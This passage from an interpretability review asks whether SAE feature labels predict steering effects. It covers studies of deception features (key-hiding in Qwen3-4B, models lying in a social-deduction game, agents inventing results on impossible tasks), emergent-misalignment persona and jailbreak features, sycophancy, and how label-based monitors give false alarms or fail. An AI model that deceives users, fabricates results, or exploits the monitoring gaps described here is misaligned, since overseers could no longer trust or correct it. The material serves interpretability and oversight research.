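A label that predicts a feature's activity well might still indicate that the feature is useful for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests this by comparing whole SAEs. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, a judge model wrote labels for 1,000 features and predicted which new texts would activate them. The judge's accuracy was the SAE's interpretability score. The researchers then steered with 100 of the labelled features and scored the results using AxBench's method.

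They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), which means the SAE with the more predictable features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

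The link varied with sparsity. Among the 15 SAEs with about 50 features active on each token, $\tau$ was 0.54, but among those with about 820, it was −0.05. Labels may be more useful when fewer features are active at a time, though 15 SAEs are too few for precise estimates.

The researchers then kept only the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence, measured by the log-probability of its top token. Steering scores rose, but $\tau$ fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. Among features with strong effects, an SAE's interpretability no longer helped much in predicting how well it would steer.

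| Steering score (out of 2) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The researchers describe the last row as a 52.5% improvement over the output score. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best, which tends to raise the final scores.

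This comparison uses one interpretability score and one steering score for each SAE, not for each labeled feature. Interpretability and steering could therefore be weakly related across SAEs but strongly related across the features within an SAE, or the reverse. The steering score also falls when the steered text is clumsy or ignores the instruction, even if its topic matches the label.

A much smaller study did compare individual features and found that the more selective ones tended to have weaker causal effects ($r = -0.56$). But it covered only ten features, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (about −0.88 to 0.11) and the true correlation could be zero.

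### Labels that describe effects

Labels based on what activates a feature may leave out the feature's effects. One fix is to write labels from those effects, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried in two ways.

1. **Vocabulary projection** applies the logit lens to the feature's output vector. A language model then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This needs only one matrix multiplication for each feature, plus the labelling itself.
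2. **Token change** amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, and averages the change in every token's logit. The label comes from the tokens that changed most. Because the change passes through the later layers, this method can detect effects that the logit lens misses.

They also combined these labels with activation-based ones, either by giving the labelling model all the evidence at once or by joining the finished labels. The table shows how often the judge picked the right steered text for features from Gemma's residual stream. The last column gives these rates corrected for guessing, as before.

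| Source of the label | Judge was right | Effects identified, after correcting for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 49.2% | 24% |
| Token change | 54.9% | 32% |
| Vocabulary projection | 56.5% | 35% |
| Best combination | About 66% | About 49% |

Combining both kinds of evidence takes little extra effort and roughly doubles the share of features whose effects the judge can identify. The judge still fails on half of the features, even when the only alternatives are random features. For MLP features, the best methods reached only 45 to 50% before the correction.

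Effect-based labels are worse at describing inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had another model use each label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A label passed if the first set activated the feature more on average, so a random label should pass about half the time. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, activation-based labels passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 74% for effect-based labels from token change and 71.2% for those from vocabulary projection. Activation-based labels are therefore still better for finding texts that activate a neuron.

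The two kinds of label often differ in content as well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests:

- In 41 cases, the labels were similar.
- In 23, the effect-based label described a broader concept.
- In another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together.
- In the remaining 13, the labels had no clear connection.

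One feature is active on text about business and competition, and promotes words about war. Its two labels make sense together because they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but someone with only the activation-based label would probably take it for an ordinary business feature. In all, 36 of the 100 features had labels that described different aspects of the feature. The share may be higher among features in general, because this sample left out every feature for which either label had failed.

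Effect-based labels can also describe features that ordinary methods can't label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never activated on Neuronpedia's texts and used the features' effect-based labels and token lists to write new prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features at least once. Many of the successful prompts were just the beginning-of-text marker and a single token, so activating a feature with them doesn't show that it has a role in normal writing.

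#### Could the new labels separate features that share an old one?

Better labels should help in some cases. Token change would probably distinguish a "hair" detector from a feature that makes the model write "hair" if the detector promotes "brush" or "salon". It would also distinguish the war feature from other business features.

Features with opposite signs are harder to tell apart by their labels. The labelling model is given both the tokens that a feature promotes and the ones it suppresses, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish between promoting and suppressing a concept. For example, if an invented feature A raises "reveal" and lowers "hide", and an invented feature B does the opposite, both could be labelled "hiding and revealing information". The token lists already contain the evidence needed to separate them, so it would be enough to require a label with one part for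 what the feature raises and another for what it lowers.

Token change would probably also miss copying features, because it averages over passages in which these features promote different words. Features that direct attention may have no useful token list, and vocabulary projection does worse in early layers.

#### Scoring a label by the effects it predicts

A better label needs a score that rewards it for describing effects, which detection and fuzzing don't do. Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring, which asks how much easier it is to guess the label after reading steered text. If $z$ is the label, $i$ a text written under steering and $g$ a text written without it, the score is

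$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

The probabilities come from a second language model, and the averages cover many prompts. Suppose this model gives the label "words about reputation" a log-probability of −20 after an ordinary text and −14 after a steered one. Then $S = 6$, so steering made the label about 400 times as likely. A score near zero means that the label was about as likely after the steered text as after the ordinary one.

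Strong steering can make almost any feature look easy to describe, because the model repeats one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same steering strength, measured by how much steering changes the next-token probabilities. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, effect-based labels for real SAE features scored higher than both labels for an untrained SAE's features and labels assigned at random, and the gap was wider with stronger steering.

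They also found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores. The two scores rate different labels for the same feature. The fuzzing score rates a label written from activating texts, and the intervention score rates one written from steered output. The correlation suggests that some features, like the one that promotes words about reputation, are easy to describe by what they do and hard to describe by what activates them. It doesn't show that labels that describe a feature's inputs better are worse at predicting its effects, or measure how often an activation-based label gives the wrong effect.

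Researchers could use intervention scoring to test whether two features with the same activation-based label, A and B, also have similar effects. They would score A's effect-based label on text from steering B, and B's on text from steering A. If each label scores as well on the other feature's text as on its own, the features have similar effects, at least in the respects the labels describe. If the scores fall to zero, the features have different roles.

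### Features that do what their labels say

The results so far mostly concern randomly chosen features with labels written by a language model. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to choose and label SAE features, and came close to LoRA's steering score on several forums. Their method helps explain why they succeeded where automatic labels had done badly.

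They treated each feature as a classifier that predicts a tag when the feature is active on more than a set share of a post's tokens. If $TP$ is the number of correct predictions, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses, the match score is

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag and $\pi_0$ is a constant that they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false alarm costs as much as ten misses. This favours features that are almost never very active outside their topic. A typical automatic label comes from texts that do activate the feature, and its author may never see the texts that would show it is too narrow or too broad.

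Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, then applied it to layer 17, which they had left out of the tuning. For each feature, they chose one of 20 steering strengths and scored it on instructions they had not used to choose it. On AxBench's rating of whether the text includes the concept, steering scored nearly as high as asking the model to write about the tag.

Some of the gain comes from the tags themselves. Prompting also worked better with tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, perhaps because a model can follow "baseball" more easily than a long description. But the method also found features that were easier to steer. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their original Neuronpedia labels, those features still steered better than random features with Neuronpedia labels, even without the filter for output score.

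The judge's scores may understate the effect, because Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that matched or nearly matched the tag but still scored zero for including the concept.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for features chosen by direction. The experiment used a probe whose direction affected how a model responded to statements. Removing the whole direction changed the response to 18.1% of statements. Ablating the 16 SAE features closest to the direction changed 6.8%, compared with 0.7% for random features. Ablating 16 features chosen both for closeness to the direction and for the output's sensitivity to them, as measured by the gradient, changed 12.1%. What a feature encodes therefore helped predict its effects, and selecting for sensitivity as well nearly doubled the number of changed responses.

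The optimistic and pessimistic results are consistent if label quality varies greatly. Huang and colleagues found that neurons affected a concept if they closely tracked it, but not if they merely had the right label. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected for close tracking, keeping only the 50 best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Their result is weak evidence about the other 99.96% of features, most of which have labels that nobody has tested so strictly.

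Jørgensen and Hansen's data may also allow a small direct count of how often features with the same tag have different effects. Their method allows several features to match the same tag, and they steered each pair separately, within one layer and one dictionary. Anyone with the steered texts could group them by tag and check whether two "baseball" features have the same effect. Such features would probably agree more often than most features that share a label, since they passed a strict test.

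### How to count divergence directly

A proper count would need a broader sample but no new methods. Most of the work would be choosing pairs so that the two groups differ systematically only in their labels.

To choose same-label pairs, one could start with a public SAE collection and group features whose labels match word for word, then group those whose labels a judge considers equivalent. Taking only a few pairs from each label would stop a large group like "plural nouns" from dominating the sample. Pairs within a layer and pairs across layers need separate results. Each SAE family also needs its own results, because Cho and colleagues advise repeating ablation checks whenever the family changes, even for the same model.

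Each same-label pair needs a different-label pair for comparison, drawn from the same layers, with similar activity and decoder rows of similar length. Two comparison groups would be useful, one with unrelated labels, such as "secrecy" and "gardening", and one with close but different labels, such as "secrecy" and "privacy". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends similar hard cases for testing whether a description distinguishes a feature from its neighbours.

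*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares the effects of steering features that seemed relevant to a model's answers on multiple-choice questions with the effects of steering random features that were active in the same run. The effect grew steadily over three steering strengths for 51.8% of the selected cases and 46.6% of the random features. Because the random features came so close, the 51.8% figure is weak evidence that the selection had found relevant features.

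Both features in a pair should be active in every text used to compare them. Features with the same label will be active together more often than features with different labels, which could bias the comparison. Requiring at least 32 shared texts for every pair would help, and so would reporting how many pairs fell short. If two features with the same label are almost never active together, the label probably covers two different kinds of text.

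Each experiment should change one feature at a time. For ablation, subtracting the feature's contribution from the model's original activations is enough, and it leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, as the survey advises. For steering, the experimenter should use several strengths and match them by how much they change the model's predictions. The coffee features show how much the result can depend on the choice of strength.

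To classify each pair of features, the study should compare their effects in strength and direction in each context, then average the comparisons. Comparing each feature's own effects between two halves of its contexts gives the highest agreement we could expect, given the noise. Some pairs will have effects too small or too variable to classify, and the study should report them separately instead of counting them as matches.

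A moderate sample could be enough. If 40% of same-label pairs diverge and 50% of comparison pairs do, about 390 pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 32 contexts per pair, and one ordinary run and two ablations for each context, the study would take about 75,000 runs of the model. Paulo and colleagues' labelling method takes about 39,000 runs, since it processes ten million tokens in chunks of 256. Pairs that share a feature or a label are not independent, so a real study would need more pairs, and steering would require additional runs.

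The same pairs could then show how far better labels help. Researchers could relabel every feature using both its inputs and its effects, then measure the divergence rate among pairs that still share a label. They should write the new labels from one set of texts and measure effects on another, because a label based on the test results would predict them too easily. If the rate falls sharply, most of the divergence came from vague or incomplete labels. Any pairs that still share a label but have effects of opposite sign would be worth studying by hand.

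## Deception, bias and persona labels put to the test

Features labelled as deception, bias or harmful personas are the ones safety researchers most want to find and control. Several groups have steered such features and measured how a model's behaviour changed. Some of the features they tested have nearly the same label, so a few can be compared directly.

### The "secret" features in Qwen3-4B

In each of 100 prompts, Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a random key, such as "xhf2l1jk", told it to keep the key hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted an answer as deceptive unless it revealed the key.

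This task involves instructed concealment, which is very different from lying. A model that replies "I can't tell you that" misleads nobody, but its answer would count as deceptive in this task. A "secret" feature might also matter here only because it helps the model read the instruction.

A feature joined the list of 112 if it seemed related to secrecy or negation and if either raising it switched the model's answer from revealing the key to hiding it or lowering it did the reverse. Because the list leaves out features that failed, we can't use it to estimate how often a feature named "secret" has this effect.

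The labels are also inconsistent. The list has 112 rows but only 108 different features, and feature 95840 in layer 8 appears as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". Counting concepts by exact label would treat this feature as three concepts and the 29 features labeled "secret" as one.

Nine rows have names about revealing things, such as "reveal", "disclosure" and "unveiling". If these features passed the same steering test, raising them helped hide the key or lowering them helped expose it, which is the opposite of what their names suggest. They may respond to the word "reveal" in an instruction not to reveal something, in which case suppressing them would weaken the instruction.

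Lim and colleagues then looked at how the ten most common features were connected, keeping only links that appeared in at least 30% of prompts. The table also shows how many features in later layers each one could have fed.

| Feature | Layer | Prompts it appeared in | Later features in the group | Features it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hiding or concealing | 7 | 63 | 9 | 3 |
| secrets/confidentiality | 8 | 86 | 8 | 6 |
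| obscuring information | 23 | 95 | 6 | 6 |
| negation and inability | 23 | 91 | 6 | 0 |
| negation | 24 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| hide / hidden | 26 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| masking or delays | 26 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| darkness and secrecy | 26 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| data privacy | 29 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| data privacy/secrets | 31 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The feature "secrets/confidentiality" feeds six others, while the similarly named "data privacy/secrets" feeds none because it comes after all the rest. "Hiding or concealing" is a fairer comparison for "secrets/confidentiality" because the two are in neighbouring layers. "Hiding or concealing" feeds three of nine possible features, and "secrets/confidentiality" feeds six of eight. Some of that gap may arise because "hiding or concealing" appeared in fewer prompts, which gave its links fewer chances to reach the 30% cutoff.

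Lowering all ten "deception features" together made the model reveal the key in every prompt where it had previously hidden the key. Raising them made the model hide the key in 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it answer honestly, by revealing the key, in 50% of the prompts where it had hidden it.

The 21% is less certain than the 50% because of how Lim and colleagues scored the answers. Broken text would count as deceptive because it doesn't contain the key, so some of the 21% may be gibberish. The revelations are real, since a model can't produce "xhf2l1jk" by accident. They tested only one steering strength, and weaker steering might not have had this reversed effect.

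Lim and colleagues also steered "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information" as a pair. Lowering both exposed the key in every prompt where the model had hidden it, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features. Raising both hid the key in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. They report p-values below 0.001, but a pair has a 1 in 29 chance (about 0.03) of ranking first by luck.

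They did not compare the individual effects of the 29 features named "secret". These features make 406 pairs, 34 of them within the same layer. Layer 4 has six, so it would be a convenient place to start.

### "Deception" features in a lying game

In Qwen3-4B, suppressing features with secrecy-related labels changed what the model revealed. A test of more deliberate lying had a different result. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which a secret leader wins by getting elected. They gave each model a made-up transcript of the first rounds and cast it as the leader. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on.

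All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten trials. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so this isn't evidence that they lie spontaneously. Each model also had only 2 to 30 trials, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting service closed.

The researchers used Gemma Scope to check which features were active while Gemma 2 lied. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

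This is less surprising for activation-based labels. When a model falsely says "I am a Liberal", an honest player could have written the same sentence, and nothing in it is about deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, including features for deception, lying and identity. They used a version of the game with snails and slugs to avoid politics. Turning features with deception labels down as far as possible did not stop the model from claiming to be a snail. The model lied when the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its lowest setting and when it was at its highest. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked for at least one simple topic.

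There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the text.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest.
- Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess, in the style of a public apology.

The last feature's label does not suggest that it could make a model honest. But with so few trials and more than 100 features, a few odd results are to be expected.

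The failure may have a cause other than the labels. If the dictionary contains no feature that controls lying, searching by label could not have found one. Lying might also depend on many redundant features, or the features that control it might be necessary for playing the game at all. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise this last possibility because some settings produced incoherent answers that contained neither a lie nor a confession. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

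They had more success without relying on labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information, and compared SAE activations when the model made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters in plots for both an 8B and a 70B Llama model.

That separation may have little to do with deception, though. In the 8B model, the features that differed most included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order naturally contains quantities and code. The study also didn't test whether the activations could classify new responses.

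Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, provide stronger evidence that a method can work without feature labels. They gave agents based on Qwen3-14B tasks that could not be completed as asked, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Some agents reported the problem, while others invented a result. For each layer $l$, the researchers computed a direction from the average activations of honest and deceptive runs:

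$$v_l = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big(\bar{g}^{\,\text{honest}}_{c,l} - \bar{g}^{\,\text{deceptive}}_{c,l}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of task types, and each $\bar{g}$ is an average over runs of one type, using only the steps before the agent's behaviour revealed the outcome. Averaging within each type first keeps the most common type from dominating the direction.

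A separate detector, trained on 1,500 runs, predicted which new runs would become deceptive. Given one deceptive run and one honest one, it ranked the deceptive run as more suspicious 89.4% of the time. When it flagged a run, the researchers added the honest direction at every layer, which turned 56% of the selected deceptive runs honest.

The method doesn't need feature names, but it needs many examples of behaviour that people have already identified as honest or deceptive. Its success doesn't show that labels caused the earlier failure, because the models, tasks and kinds of deception were all different. Li and colleagues also changed every layer at once, a much broader intervention than steering one feature.

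### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

An older experiment measured more carefully how the effects of safety-related features differ from what their labels suggest. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias, political views and neutrality. The researchers steered each one and scored the model on multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, so they looked for effects within that range.

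Some features had the effects their labels suggest. Raising the "Pro-life, anti-abortion" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising a feature for left-wing politics reduced it by 47%.

The "gender bias awareness" feature was less predictable. Raising it increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, though someone might have hoped it would make the model more careful about stereotypes. The age bias score rose even more, by 13%, but the feature doesn't necessarily activate on texts about age.

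In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it gave several completions, some with "she" and some with "he". At a factor of 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added a note about nursing being a historically female profession. The steered output showed more awareness of gender bias in one sense and more stereotyping in another. The label fits both, so the experimenters couldn't have used it to predict which way the bias score would move.

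The immigration results were stranger. Raising a feature that responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, while raising the anti-abortion feature changed it by 21.6%.

The anti-abortion label may still be accurate. Durmus and colleagues also prompted the model with opinions about abortion and asked it about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt generally supported abortion rights and 51.5% of the time when it generally opposed abortion. These opinions often go together in the texts that models learn from, so a feature could represent one of them accurately and still affect the other. The weak effect of the immigration feature is harder to explain this way.

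Raising a political neutrality feature moved the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets 50% as a neutral position, but a model that answers a two-way question at random would also score 50%. Raising the feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 24%, so someone who looked only at the change might think the feature pushes the model to the right.

Several of the 29 labels are near-synonyms. One pair is "Objectivity, impartiality, unbiasedness" and "Neutrality, impartiality, objectivity". Other pairs cover political neutrality, republicanism and agreement. Anthropic plotted the effects of all 29 features but did not compare these pairs. The underlying results could be used to count how many of these few pairs differ in their effects, although each estimate is noisy because it is based on ten sampled answers per question.

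Anthropic concluded that the contexts that activate a feature need not match the behaviour it produces. The experiment is two years old and covered 29 of the millions of features in one model, but later work on personas supports the conclusion.

### Sarcastic and toxic personas

Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, sometimes makes it give malicious answers on other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for its causes in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

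They first found the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after training on bad advice. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that made it most misaligned. They interpreted the features only after this selection. They labeled the strongest "toxic persona" and the next three "sarcastic advice", "sarcasm/satire" and "sarcasm in fiction".

In ordinary documents, one of the three sarcasm features is active on long passages of sarcastic advice, another on sarcastic remarks reported in the third person, and the third on sarcastic lines from fictional characters. In chat data, all three are most active when someone tells the model to be sarcastic, so a labeller who saw only the chats could easily give them the same label.

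The persona features have related but different effects. Steering with "sarcasm/satire" made the model give factually wrong answers, while "sarcasm in fiction" controlled satirical or absurd answers most sensitively. The "toxic persona" feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without reducing its factual accuracy. The features' decoder directions were more similar to one another than those of random features, but far from identical.

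The way the features were selected and the answers scored could have affected these differences. All ten features had passed a test for causing misalignment, so they were bound to have some effects in common. For each feature, Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, and their grader counted satirical answers as incoherent. A feature that produces a lot of satire may therefore have been tested at a lower strength than the others.

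Training on different data also activated different features. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in two of the sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature labelled "understatement". This fits the steering results, but the comparison of absurd answers used only one training run for each dataset.

OpenAI later studied features whose activity had fallen after the same kind of training, and found that raising some of them made misaligned models behave well again (*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, 2025). The ten most effective included features labeled "directive advice", "planning advice", "lifestyle advice" and "supportive peer advice". So "sarcastic advice" and "directive advice" share a word but have opposite effects on misalignment. Someone who searched for "advice" and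 suppressed every match would suppress both.

Two of the same ten features share the label "answer in Q&A", apart from an added "(a)" and "(b)". Both helped to restore good behaviour, so their effects had the same sign, at least on this measure.

Raising many of these features corrected a misaligned model, but lowering them in the original model did little to make it misaligned. Changing the misaligned persona features could both cause and correct misalignment. OpenAI describes the first group as protective features and the second as active drivers of misalignment. An experimenter who only lowered features in a well-behaved model would probably conclude that many of the protective ones had no role.

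### Two jailbreak features with nearly the same description

Because Wang and colleagues named their features after measuring the features' effects, their results don't show how well names predict effects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, worked in the opposite order. They trained one version of each of four open models on good advice and another on bad advice, then found the features whose activity differed most between the two. They picked 126 of these by their descriptions, favouring those about jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and harm, and then steered each one.

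Twenty-five of the 126 features, about 20%, made a well-behaved model misaligned. Features chosen at random from the same pool were much less effective at this. For each feature, the researchers recorded the highest rate of misaligned answers it produced without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The table gives the average of these rates for the three models in which they tested random features.

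| Model | Chosen by description | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The descriptions were therefore useful for finding candidates, even though most of the candidates failed.

Two of the successful features, both in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, are the closest thing in this literature to a controlled comparison of safety labels. They are titled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" and "Jailbreak Prompt Detector". Their longer descriptions are almost the same, since both describe requests that try to get the assistant to act in an "uncensored" mode.

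| | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | Jailbreak Prompt Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens promoted, by the logit lens | "immoral", "unethical", "sinister" | "unrestricted", "freely", "allow" |
| Misaligned answers when raised | 62.1% | 12.1% |
| Steering strength for that result | 5,200 | 8,000 |
| Incoherent answers at that strength | 9.6% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned answers when lowered: medical model (35.0% before) | 5.4% | 22.1% |
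| Legal model (25.4% before) | 16.3% | 22.9% |
| Security model (27.1% before) | 6.3% | 13.8% |

Each percentage comes from 240 answers, so the gap between 62.1% and 12.1% is far too large to be sampling noise. The comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Vetter and colleagues tested no strength above 8,000. The second feature still produced very few incoherent answers at that strength, so a stronger push might have had more effect.

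Both features push the model in the same direction, but they differ in strength and probably in target. The promoted tokens suggest that the first makes the model act like a villain, whereas the second makes it act as if it had no restrictions. An effect-based label would have distinguished them before anyone ran a steering experiment.

The logit lens was less helpful for the Gemma 2 feature "Prescriptive Gender Morality", which produced 35% misaligned answers. Its top tokens included "MLLoader" and "InputBorder". These code fragments have no obvious connection to the label or the effect, so steering was the only way to find out what the feature would do.

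Even steering results depend on whether a feature is raised or lowered. Raising "AI Colonization Briefing", another feature in Gemma 3, produced only 4.4% misaligned answers. But lowering it in the medical model cut misalignment from 35% to 4.2%, slightly better than lowering the "Harmful Jailbreak Persona". Across the four models, how much misalignment a feature caused when raised did not predict how much lowering it would reduce misalignment. A feature could therefore have a strong causal role in a misaligned model and a weak one in the original.

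### Refusal and sycophancy

Refusal is a natural target for steering because it is easy to recognise and developers often want more or less of it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used no automatic labels. They asked Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the features that were active as it refused, of which there were fewer than 100.

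Any of the candidate features could accurately be labeled "active during refusals". The researchers then raised each candidate's activation in turn and measured refusals on 250 other prompts. In the sample of features they show, five increased refusals and the rest did not. All of these features were active in the same answer, so observing them in different texts can't explain their different effects.

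Feature 22373, the strongest, also had effects that the word "refusal" wouldn't suggest. The next table shows what happened when O'Brien and colleagues held its activation at a fixed value.

| | No steering | Held at 10 | Held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
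| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The model never refused a knowledge or mathematics question, so excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. The feature may have another role in ordinary reasoning, or holding it at a high value may damage later computation. Ablating it at its usual activation on mathematics questions would help distinguish these explanations.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, poses a further difficulty because the label itself covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates three of them. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the answer it would otherwise give:

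- In sycophantic agreement, $y = c$ although $y^* \neq c$. The model would normally say 6, but says 5 because the user did.
- In genuine agreement, $y = c = y^*$.
- In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is right.

Sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement can produce exactly the same words, so a label based on agreeing answers could cover both. A feature for praise could also be labeled "sycophancy". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites earlier research that found sycophantic agreement and praise to be mechanistically separable. If so, suppressing a "sycophancy" feature might stop the praise but leave the false agreement in place.

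A direction can also mix behaviours that we would like to keep apart. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a steering vector that the researchers had built to reduce sycophancy and found that it represented agreement in general. On difficult factual questions, steering with the vector reduced agreement with correct claims by 30% with a neutral prompt but by only 3% with a casual one.

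The model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time on casual prompts, compared with 5% on neutral ones. A test on casual prompts alone would therefore have made the direction look quite specific to sycophancy. On neutral prompts, where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove, the direction mostly made the model less willing to agree with the truth.

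## What oversight can and cannot rest on a label

With the sycophancy vector, the name was at fault. But oversight can go wrong even when every label is accurate, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. Overseers choose features by their labels.
2. Labels come from the texts that activate the features.
3. What activates a feature does not settle how it affects the output.
4. The right decision depends on how the feature affects the output.
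5. Overseers can therefore make the wrong decision even when every label is accurate.

### Objections to the argument

Overseers can choose features by their measured effects instead of their labels. OpenAI's researchers measured the effects of GPT-4o's persona features before interpreting them. But searching a feature dictionary for the word "deception" takes seconds, so many people will choose features that way.

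Labels can be based on the tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes as well as the texts that activate the feature. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied that model in 2025, describes how researchers used both to interpret the model's features. This helps, but the promoted tokens can have no obvious connection to the feature's effect, as the "Prescriptive Gender Morality" feature showed.

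Activation is also evidence about effects. About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked by description could make a well-behaved model misaligned, while a much smaller share of random features could. Descriptions are therefore very useful for choosing which features to test, but a poor basis for choosing which to switch off. Better evidence is often quick to get. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points to a footnote in Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the effects of ablating features correlated much more closely with a quick estimate of each feature's influence than with its activation.

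The claim that decisions depend on effects is the easiest to attack because it isn't always true. A smoke alarm is useful even though it has no influence on the fire, and some oversight works the same way. The argument therefore applies only to some uses of labels.

Any evidence can mislead, but this case is awkward because checking the labels against more texts won't reveal that features with the same label play different causal roles.

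### Raising an alarm

A feature can be used to monitor a behavior if it correlates reliably with that behavior, even if it doesn't cause it. For example, a feature that is active whenever a model withholds something the user asked for could be an excellent monitor, even if ablating it changes nothing and it is therefore useless for steering. A feature that promotes concealment and one that restrains it might both be active whenever concealment is a possibility, in which case either would work for flagging those cases.

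A feature's label doesn't show how reliable an alarm based on that feature would be. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a feature labelled as mentions of climate change is active on 96.7% of tokens, and one labelled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" is active on 93.9%. An alarm triggered by either feature would go off almost constantly. Raising the threshold wouldn't always help, because some features reach their highest activation on the marker that opens every text.

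Even a feature with a good detection score can make a poor alarm if the behaviour is rare. For example, a model might conceal something in one conversation out of 10,000, and a feature might be active in 90% of those conversations and 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, the feature would classify 94.5% of them correctly. But in a million ordinary conversations it would raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A developer therefore has to test an alarm on something like ordinary traffic.

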